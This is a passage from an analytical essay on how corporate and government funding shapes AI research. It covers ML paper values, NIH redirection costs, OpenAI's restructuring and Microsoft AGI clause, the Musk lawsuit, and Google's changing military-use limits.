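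Performance was a stated value in 87 per cent of the papers, generalisation in 79 per cent and efficiency in 73 per cent. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Seventy-one per cent did not mention any societal need or effect, and only 3 per cent made a rigorous attempt to connect the research with a societal need. Between 2008–2009 and 2018–2019, the share of papers with corporate ties nearly doubled to 79 per cent, the share with ties to the largest technology companies rose more than fivefold to 58 per cent, and the share with university ties fell to 81 per cent.

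Researchers were competing for scores on DARPA's speech tests in the 1980s and on the Penn Treebank in the 1990s, long before most of these corporate ties existed, so the field's concern with performance does not appear to have come from companies. A fairer test of corporate influence would compare papers with and without corporate ties from the same years. If half of the 100 papers came from the later period, only about ten of those had no corporate tie, which is too few for a useful comparison. The most cited papers are also an unusual group, since other researchers may cite a paper because it reports a better score.

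In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Hagendorff and Meding found that industry papers discuss social aspects of technology as well as technical questions. This is compatible with the finding by Klinger and colleagues that companies publish relatively little on ethics and law, because a technical paper can include a paragraph on social effects without being about them. Hagendorff and Meding complain that few papers disclose conflicts of interest. They think company ties probably steer research agendas, but they present this as an assumption.

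### Other explanations for the same figures

The selection problem also applies to companies, which may hire people who already do the work they want. When a specialist in large language models moves from a university to Google, her next paper counts as industry research even if her goals haven't changed. The publication studies that compare institutions don't rule this out.

Deep learning may also have gained ground in both companies and universities because it suited the available hardware, an effect Hooker calls the hardware lottery. As Klinger and colleagues retell it, researchers had introduced many of the key concepts in the 1950s and 1980s but could not use them at scale until suitable hardware, software and data became available in the 2010s. The most important chips were graphics processors, which engineers had designed for video games, and no AI funder had planned their use in deep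 learning.

The available hardware explains the start of the deep learning boom better than what followed. Once deep learning worked, it attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure, and these made deep learning work better still. By then company money partly determined what hardware was available, so it makes little sense to treat hardware and funding as rival explanations for the boom in the 2020s.

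Researchers can also converge on one method without any pressure from a funder. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and developing an alternative. Each has strong reasons to work on the dominant one, even if everyone would be better off if some of them worked on the alternative. A young researcher in 2018 who wanted citations and job offers had good reason to choose deep learning, regardless of who funded the work.

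Klinger and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and does not show causes. They suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies to see whether their topics change. That would be an improvement, although people who change jobs often want to change topics too. The most direct evidence of pressure they mention is a single case, Google's opposition to a paper on the risks of large language models. They say this eventually led to the dismissal of two of the company's ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In that case a company tried to stop its own employees from publishing something, which is different from changing what a field studies.

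### How much it costs to move a scientist

There is better evidence on this question from biomedical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also holds one-off competitions for research on topics it has chosen, usually worth $2 million to $3 million each. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction.

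He first measured how far each scientist would have to move from their earlier research to enter each competition. A program compared the competition's announcement with the scientist's earlier papers and gave a high score when both repeatedly used the same rare terms. He then paired scientists with competitions, which produced 20.2 million combinations. The scientist applied in only about 5 out of every 10,000.

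More money also attracts more competitors, which lowers everyone's chance of winning. Ignoring this would have led Myers to underestimate how much money matters to scientists. He could not observe how many rivals each scientist expected, so he first predicted every scientist's probability of applying from the amount of money available and their closeness to the topic. Then, for each scientist, he added up the others' probabilities to get the expected number of rivals. This method assumes that one scientist's closeness to the topic affects another's decision to apply only by increasing the competition.

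After accounting for rivals, he compared the effects of money and topic familiarity on scientists' decisions to apply. In one version of the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in a topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work raised the chance of applying about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the money. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around their average.) His main result is that moving a scientist one standard deviation further from earlier work takes a fourfold increase in expected funding.

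One standard deviation is not very far. Myers illustrates it with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close follow-up would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, and an average next project would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Moving from the dengue project to the HIV-related one would take the fourfold increase. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that being among the closest 1 per cent of scientists to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. Most applicants in such competitions were therefore already working on similar topics.

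Myers also asked whether winning a grant changed what scientists went on to publish. Better scientists win more often, so he compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years, as he reports in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a summary for general readers.

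How the NIH chooses topics could distort the estimate. Staff told Myers that they often use these competitions to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have avoided those topics because they found them dull or unpromising, in which case he has overestimated the cost of distance alone. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, and those requests may favour topics that scientists find promising, which would make the estimate too low.

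The abstract of Myers's working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the cost of changing a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. In the 2019 summary, he estimates that scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, a change he says is common in the data. The abstract of the published article gives no dollar figure, but it says that more productive scientists tend to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) cites Myers's study and a newer one by Baruffaldi and Gaessler for the claim that researchers face large adjustment costs.

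### What $100 million could redirect

At Myers's figure of $4 million per scientist, a funder with $100 million could get 25 scientists to change their research by 30 per cent, if it can promise the money to particular people.

A competition costs the funder more for each scientist who does the new work. Applicants take their chance of winning into account, so if that chance is one in five, the prize has to be $20 million for the expected payment to be $4 million. The funder can afford five prizes of that size, so 20 of the 25 scientists willing to apply get no money and can go back to what they were doing. Grants in Myers's data averaged about $1.9 million over their full term, so both $4 million and $20 million are well above normal. If the change fades as it did among NIH winners, the funder will also have to pay again after about five years or lose much of the effect.

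These numbers may be badly wrong for AI. A biomedical scientist who changes topic often needs new equipment, and single instruments routinely cost more than $100,000. An AI researcher can sometimes change topic with the same computers and free software, which would make redirection much cheaper. But if the new topic involves training large models, $4 million might not cover the compute. AI researchers may also have well-paid industry jobs as an alternative, whereas the usual alternative for Myers's scientists was an ordinary NIH grant.

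The size of the programme matters too. Myers studied competitions worth a few million dollars and assumed that one scientist's decision did not affect another's. A $100 million programme might change the field even if no established scientists switched topics, because universities could create posts in the new topic and doctoral students could start there with no earlier work to give up.

Companies can redirect research more easily than the NIH can, because they can assign employees to a project or hire people who already want to work on it. The scientists Myers studied mostly choose their own projects with little oversight, so the NIH has to attract them with funding. His estimate is therefore most relevant to governments and donors who hope to draw university researchers to a neglected AI topic. It suggests that modest grants will mainly support people already close to the topic.

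### When private money replaces federal money

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, citing rising corporate funding as one reason. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) opens with this example and examines what happens to university research after such cuts.

Governments may cut a field's funding because it has run out of good ideas, and its output would then have fallen anyway. Comparing fields that lost money with fields that did not may therefore not show the effect of the cut. To avoid this problem, Babina and colleagues looked for federal research programmes whose total funding fell by at least 40 per cent in one year and later recovered, with no large change in the two years before. They argue that such sudden, temporary cuts usually come from politics, for example when Congress reserves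 money for something else and an agency has to make up the difference. They compared the 61 programmes that fitted with 210 that had never had a large cut.

They then identified the people who depended on each programme. Their data cover every research grant at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017 and everyone paid from those grants. A person counted as affected if more than half of their funding came from one of the 61 programmes before its cut. They traced about 1,300 affected people and 16,700 others through patents, biomedical publications and tax records.

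In an invented example, affected researchers go from 1 paper a year before the cut to 0.9 after it, while the others go from 1 to 1.05. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, which is a loss of 0.15 papers a year. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cut. Babina and colleagues checked that the groups had not already been diverging, and they allowed for differences between lead researchers and for events in particular university departments. The effects came from people who had not won a grant recently, as expected, since they were the ones who needed new money.

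Affected researchers lost 14 per cent of their total funding. In fields that received any private money, their private funding rose by 29 per cent, which made up for part of the loss. They published about 15 per cent less, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited. Their chance of holding a patent roughly doubled, while their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80 per cent. The last two figures are less certain because both events were rare. The average chance of either was only 0.23 per cent a year, or about three people a year in a group of 1,300.

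Babina and colleagues think the likeliest explanation for the increase in patenting is that companies attach different conditions to their money, since a shortage of money alone would not lead researchers to patent more. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish results or use them in their own business, while companies' contracts with universities give the sponsor broad rights. When a private firm ended up owning a patent, that firm had funded the research in more than 40 per cent of cases, compared with the 1.6 per cent expected by chance. However, total funding and the mix of funders changed at the same time, so the study can't fully separate the effect of having less money from the effect of company money.

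These results are compatible with Myers's because the studies mostly measured different things. Myers measured whether scientists changed topic and found that getting them to do so takes a lot of money. Babina and colleagues mostly measured how basic the work was, how it reached the public and who owned it. A chemist who loses a federal grant can keep studying the same molecules with a company's money and patent work that might otherwise have gone into a journal. An AI researcher who changes funders could likewise keep the same topic but publish less of the work.

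The study covers university researchers in many fields, but its publication data are entirely biomedical, so it gives no estimate for AI. DARPA's 2004 cut of 43 per cent just met the 40 per cent threshold, but an estimate based on it could be misleading. Officials made the cut partly because companies were already paying for more university research. If computer scientists who had depended on DARPA were compared with colleagues who had relied on the National Science Foundation, any difference might therefore reflect a shift towards companies' interests that was already under way.

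## OpenAI's mission and its contract with Microsoft, 2015 to 2026

Outsiders can compare OpenAI's goals and funding over a decade, which they can do for few other AI developers. OpenAI has described its mission on public tax forms since 2016 and announced the main terms of its largest deals, and a lawsuit by one of its founders brought some early emails into court.

Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, were among OpenAI's founders in 2015. That May, Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Merchant, who quotes the email in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group, suspects that the founders mainly wanted to hold Google back and attract its researchers. But the email is also compatible with another motive. According to *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.* (Kahn, 2020),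 Musk told journalists he feared that a single corporation would control a very powerful technology.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges from donors. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024). OpenAI's assets at the time included a $10 million loan from Altman.

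In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, which directors normally owe to a company and its shareholders. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Keeping this promise could cost investors a lot of money, so it would be a good test of whether OpenAI put humanity ahead of their returns. However, the wording is loose, and OpenAI left the details to be settled case by case.

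### Capped profits and Microsoft's first billion

Musk left the board in early 2018, and Altman later told *Wired* that the mission needed far more money than he had first thought. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), saying it would have to invest billions of dollars in compute and staff. The nonprofit's board would control the new company, and investors had to agree in writing that the Charter came before their returns. Board members with a financial stake could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

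OpenAI said it was working only on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. That spring, Altman told an audience he had no idea how the company would make money. He had made investors what he called a soft promise to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. It became the preferred partner for selling technology that OpenAI developed on the way to AGI, but AGI itself would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI also agreed to rent computers only from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so some of the money would return to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore had good commercial reasons to invest even if it thought AGI was decades away.

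OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times the money they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to earn $1 billion before the cap had any effect. On the same terms, if a $1 billion investment produced $150 billion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $50 billion. To reach the cap in ten years, an investment would have to grow by about 58 per cent a year. These figures are only an illustration for Microsoft, because both companies refused to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was.

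OpenAI negotiated a profit cap with each investor and expected to offer later investors lower caps. But the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collected press reports that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years, and an investment growing by less than 20 per cent a year would never reach its cap.

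Under the cap, investors would therefore give up very little unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. OpenAI expected AGI to make it that profitable, so its promise to the nonprofit could have been sincere.

### Investors ask for a different company

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, who soon returned. Fortune (2025) reported that the episode showed investors that the board could endanger their money, and that they told Altman they did not want to be in that position again. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly claimed about 49 per cent of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder, but it had no seat on the board.

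Investors put their demands in writing in late 2024, when they provided $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted into a more conventional business without profit caps. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, describes these terms in The Conversation. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment, so if OpenAI had missed the condition, it could have had to repay a large sum while it was trying to buy more compute.

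The Japanese investor SoftBank attached a similar condition to $22.5 billion in funding the following year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Despite these conditions, it is hard to say how far the investors pushed OpenAI, since Altman and his colleagues also wanted the conversion and thought they needed it to attract large investors.

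OpenAI dropped its plan to separate the business completely from the nonprofit in May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The profit caps would be removed but the nonprofit would stay in control, so investors did not get everything they wanted. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI raised $8.3 billion that August at a valuation of $300 billion, and that investors had offered five times the amount it sought. They may have cared more about removing the caps than about who formally controlled the company.

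### Who owns OpenAI since October 2025

The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh both shareholders' interests and a public benefit named in its charter. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's share as 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's as roughly 27 per cent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

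OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foundation, gave up nearly three-quarters of its ownership of the company. Ebrahim writes that it gave up that much of its control, but it still appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time. His stronger objection is that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people meant to supervise the company were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI said that the overlap would avoid fragmented governance and that a second director would leave the company's board within a year.

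The new structure also changed when the nonprofit gets paid. Suppose investors and staff had been entitled to a total of $200 billion under the old caps. If the company eventually made $100 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would get $26 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If it made $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $800 billion under the caps, but would now get $260 billion. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the company made about $270 billion.

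The nonprofit thus does better than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if OpenAI makes the sort of fortune the cap was designed for. OpenAI partly compensated the nonprofit with a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17 per cent a year. The warrant's value depends on terms that OpenAI's description leaves out.

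Altman explained dropping the cap in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*. He said that capped profits made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Competition makes enormous profits less likely for any one company. It also lets investors take their money to a rival without a cap, which was probably the more pressing problem. The year before, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* had said that the company's capped-profit model "drives our commitment to safety".

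### The mission in the tax filings

US charities describe their mission each year on a form for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Willison (2026) explains in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the IRS can use this description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. He collected OpenAI's entries for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Main purpose | Wording on safety | Free of the need for financial return? |
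|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity "as a whole", and share plans openly | Help the world build safe AI | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the sentence on openness | Unchanged | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | Unchanged | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | Yes |
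| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Unchanged, apart from the added "safely" | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | No mention |

The 2024 version of OpenAI's mission statement dropped the word "safely" and all other references to safe AI, a change that Ebrahim drew attention to. OpenAI had referred to safe AI in some form since 2016 but added that word only in 2022, according to the texts printed in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Gioino mistakenly wrote that "safely" was in every earlier filing.

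The new sentence in the tax form is almost the same as one OpenAI used in its 2018 Charter and again in 2019, when it announced its for-profit arm. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". In 2018 and 2019, however, OpenAI followed the sentence with a commitment to try to build safe AGI, which it left out of the tax form. It still discusses safety as part of its mission on its website.

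The removal of the phrase about financial return is a poor guide to when OpenAI's conduct changed, because OpenAI kept the phrase in its filings for 2019 to 2023, when it already had investors who expected a return. The removal is better evidence of what outsiders can now hold OpenAI to. Ebrahim argues that without any mention of safety in the mission, outsiders will struggle to hold either board accountable for safety. The terms agreed with the attorneys general partly fill this gap by giving a safety committee power over releases.

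### Five principles in April 2026

Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI announced a new contract with Microsoft and the trial of Musk's lawsuit began. He listed five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He uses "democratisation" to mean wide access to AI and democratic decisions about it, and "resilience" to mean working with governments and other companies against dangers such as engineered pathogens.

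The Charter mentions AGI a dozen times, while Altman's principles mention it twice. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift from a future AGI towards present-day politics. Some older commitments also became vaguer. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with other AGI projects and governments to solve safety problems "before proceeding further", but he does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it.

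Several principles support what OpenAI was already doing. Altman wants to give people powerful AI tools, which requires products, and to make AI cheap for everyone, which requires data centres. The Decoder sees the list as partly a justification for the company's business decisions and probably also an indirect answer to criticism of its Pentagon deal. In the fifth principle, OpenAI reserves the right to change course, but Altman promises to explain when, how and why its principles change. As an example, he says OpenAI might in future trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience.

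### How the AGI clause worked

For several years, the definition of AGI also mattered commercially. Under the AGI clause in its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI (Exame, 2026). The clause fitted the 2019 idea that AGI should belong to the nonprofit, but it also meant that Microsoft was funding progress that could end some of those rights.

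OpenAI could use the clause as a bargaining threat because it wanted to escape the contract and had the power to declare AGI. But by declaring AGI, it might have lost the goodwill of its largest supplier of compute and money. Microsoft had reason to turn early models into products quickly and to insist on a definition of AGI that would keep OpenAI from declaring it at will.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would have reached AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This would have protected Microsoft, because OpenAI expected only $3.4 billion in annualised revenue in 2024 and could hardly have claimed to be close. The definition also gave OpenAI a reason to pursue profit if it wanted to be free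 of the clause. A very profitable office assistant might have qualified as AGI when a system that made major scientific discoveries did not.

The contract is not public, and accounts of it differ. Mint reports that the clause defined AGI much as the Charter does, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Both accounts could be correct if the companies used the financial test to decide when the Charter's definition had been met.

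OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for its 2025 conversion, and the two companies renegotiated their contract. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that a panel of independent experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that did not depend on AGI.

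| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who confirms AGI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No confirmation needed |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
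| Sales through other cloud companies | Restricted | Allowed for all products |

Under the October version, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by itself, but it had new reasons to want a quick verdict from the panel. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. In a year with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $10 billion, so verification a year earlier could save OpenAI about that much. Microsoft would want a slower verdict, but it had less to fear from AGI than before because it could keep using the models through 2032 and could now pursue AGI itself. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

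A dispute about cloud sales apparently ended the clause. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft feared that this would break its contract with OpenAI, and Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

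Altman had said earlier in 2026 that AGI felt "pretty close", which may have made both companies keener to stop tying contract terms to it. Disagreement about AGI was harmless while it seemed distant, but might have led to a legal dispute over billions of dollars once it seemed near. Since April, OpenAI has had no financial reason under this contract to announce AGI early, and Microsoft has had none to deny it, though Microsoft still gains from OpenAI's growth as a shareholder. An AGI announcement would now be easier to believe in one respect, because it would no longer release OpenAI from payments, but OpenAI would also not have to convince a panel that the claim was true.

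### Musk's lawsuit

Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of using his support for a charity to build a business that would make them rich. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that he had given $38 million, while an earlier account put the figure at more than $44 million. He wanted the court to remove both men and award over $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he was trying to help his own AI company, xAI.

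One legal question was whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which would have bound OpenAI to use them for the original purpose. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that question a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). She found the founders' emails highly suggestive, but not enough alone to show that he was likely to win. She refused to block the conversion but offered to speed up the trial (Fortune, 2025).

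On 18 May 2026 nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they had deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

The first question on the verdict form was whether the time limit for suing had passed. The jurors answered yes, so under their instructions they skipped the questions about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or unjustly enriched itself, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose. The result also shows that when an organisation changes its goal in small steps over several years, a donor who waits until the change is unmistakable may be too late to sue.

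Musk said he would appeal. Because other parts of the case were still open, he asked the court on 19 May for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. By August 2026 the judge had not granted the request, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims mostly concern competition, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals to shut out rivals such as xAI. In July the judge appointed a mediator for all claims without a final judgment, according to MLex (2026).

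### Compute for safety, closed teams and products

OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety research is a better test of its priorities than any mission statement. That July, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

The 20 per cent that OpenAI had promised the team was a share of its 2023 compute, so it would be only 4 per cent of the total if the company's supply grew fivefold. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that his group had struggled to get compute and that safety had come second to "shiny products".

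These accounts come from people who were unhappy with the company, and outsiders can't check them without records of who received compute. But the accounts are consistent with each other, and OpenAI's income was growing quickly at the time. If product income was funding the mission, a team with a written promise of compute should have been among the first to benefit.

The news site Platformer, cited by Ebrahim, reported that OpenAI has since disbanded its "mission alignment" team as well. Closing a team is weaker evidence than withholding compute, because a company can move the staff elsewhere and continue the work. How much the closure shows depends on what the staff did next, which the report does not establish.

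OpenAI's 2019 plan to leave commercial products until after AGI did not last. That year, OpenAI LP had about 100 people working on capabilities, safety and policy. By 2026 most of its revenue came from business customers, who had once accounted for 30 per cent. Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, reports Brockman as saying that the company had struggled early in the year to win users for its coding agent, Codex, against Anthropic's Claude Code, and had concentrated on improving the product. These changes do not show that OpenAI did less research than before.

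### Does the mission need this much money?

OpenAI's argument for raising money has changed since 2019, when it wanted billions of dollars mainly to build larger AI systems. In his 2025 letter, Altman said OpenAI needed hundreds of billions, and perhaps eventually trillions, to make its services available to all of humanity. He wrote that people already wanted more AI than OpenAI could supply, and that serving them was one of the most direct ways to fulfil its mission.

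The older argument is hard to dismiss, because training the largest models is extremely expensive and a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges could not have kept up with Google for long. Anyone who thinks humanity will be better off if OpenAI is among the first to build AGI therefore has good reason to want it to raise money, but the expense won't persuade people who doubt this.

If each new user counts as a benefit to humanity, as the newer argument implies, the mission is almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary business growth. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that commercial success also increases the value of the Foundation's shares, which pay for its philanthropy. That is true, but the shares give the Foundation the same financial interest in growth as any other shareholder, so it would lose money if its directors held back a profitable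 product they thought was unsafe.

Ebrahim thinks OpenAI has put profit ahead of safety, and he cites the new mission statement as an explicit sign. The wording is the weakest part of his case because OpenAI had used the same sentence since 2018. The investors' conditions, the end of the profit cap, and the reported failure to deliver compute to Superalignment are better evidence. They show that OpenAI gave investors more when it needed their money and, if the reports are right, gave safety researchers less than it had promised. They don't show that Altman stopped believing in the mission, since he could sincerely think that OpenAI has to win customers before it can do any good.

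Ebrahim also points out that a charity can keep more than a quarter of the shares when a company raises capital. When the California health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80 per cent of its equity to a nonprofit foundation. But Health Net presumably needed far less new capital than OpenAI, and each large investment shrinks the share of existing owners who don't add money. Regulators could probably have demanded more than 26 per cent for the Foundation, though it might have had difficulty keeping a majority through several more rounds of fundraising.

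### Plans for a public share offering

OpenAI capped the returns of its first investors in 2019, but by March 2026 it was guaranteeing private-equity firms such as TPG and Advent a minimum return of 17.5 per cent and early access to its newest models, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI Guarantees 17.5% Minimum Returns to Private Market Investors* (Inabinet, 2026). Anthropic was also courting these firms.

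On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public. It announced the filing because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a similar step a week earlier, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion at the time of the Musk verdict.

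OpenAI later postponed the listing. According to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, Brockman told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that he thought the company would be ready to go public in 2027. He also said that annualised revenue had grown by 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because the enterprise business had doubled.

OpenAI will have to publish its filing, with audited accounts, before it can sell shares to the public. The accounts should show how much it spends on research and development compared with sales and marketing, though companies don't have to report safety research separately.

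## Limits on military use at Google and Anthropic

Investors pressed OpenAI to loosen its commitments. Some of the clearest pressure on Google and Anthropic has come from the US military, which wants to use AI in ways the companies have at times refused to allow.

Google's first limit on military use came with its acquisition of DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board and a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or intelligence purposes. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later described the promise in an interview. Neither company has published the text, so outsiders can't tell how binding it was or who could waive it. Facebook had reportedly wanted DeepMind too, which probably helped the founders get their terms.

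The promise covered only DeepMind's technology, which became awkward as DeepMind grew more important. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team, and the combined group now builds Gemini, which Google sells widely. *TIME* reported in 2024 that about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 per cent of the staff, had signed a letter asking Google to drop its military customers.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

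The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with drone video. It wanted software to pick out objects such as vehicles, and Google supplied machine-learning tools and help in using them. After the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in March 2018, several thousand employees said in a signed letter that the company "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review, but in June it told staff that it would not renew the contract.

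A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technology whose main purpose was to injure people. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. A narrow reading of the list might have allowed Maven itself, because the main purpose of software that labels objects in drone video isn't to injure people.

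Staff clearly changed Google's limits on military work in 2018, but Google could afford what they asked for. The Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, and internal emails obtained by reporters suggested it might grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.2 per cent of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company. In October Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also admitted that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it may not have won the contract even without those principles.

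### What Google removed in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but it doesn't rule out weapons or surveillance by name. Hassabis, one of the founders who had asked for the ban on military use eleven years earlier, explained the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

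He may have changed his mind as the technology and the world changed. Google had commercial reasons as well. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all allowing some military or intelligence use of their models, and Google had been rebuilding its government business for years. While the old list was in force, it won shares of an Israeli government cloud contract in 2021 and a large Pentagon one in 2022. Its employees also had less influence than in 2018. When some of them held sit-ins over the Israeli contract in April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count.

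The revision therefore changed Google's stated limits more abruptly than its conduct. The military role of its AI models then grew. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google one of four agreements worth up to $200 million each, and in December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its roughly three million staff, with Gemini as the first model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that people could use it to research, format documents and analyse video or imagery. Analysing video and imagery is close to what Google's employees had objected to in Maven, although the announcement does not show that anyone uses Gemini to choose targets.

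### Anthropic's contract and the two uses it refused

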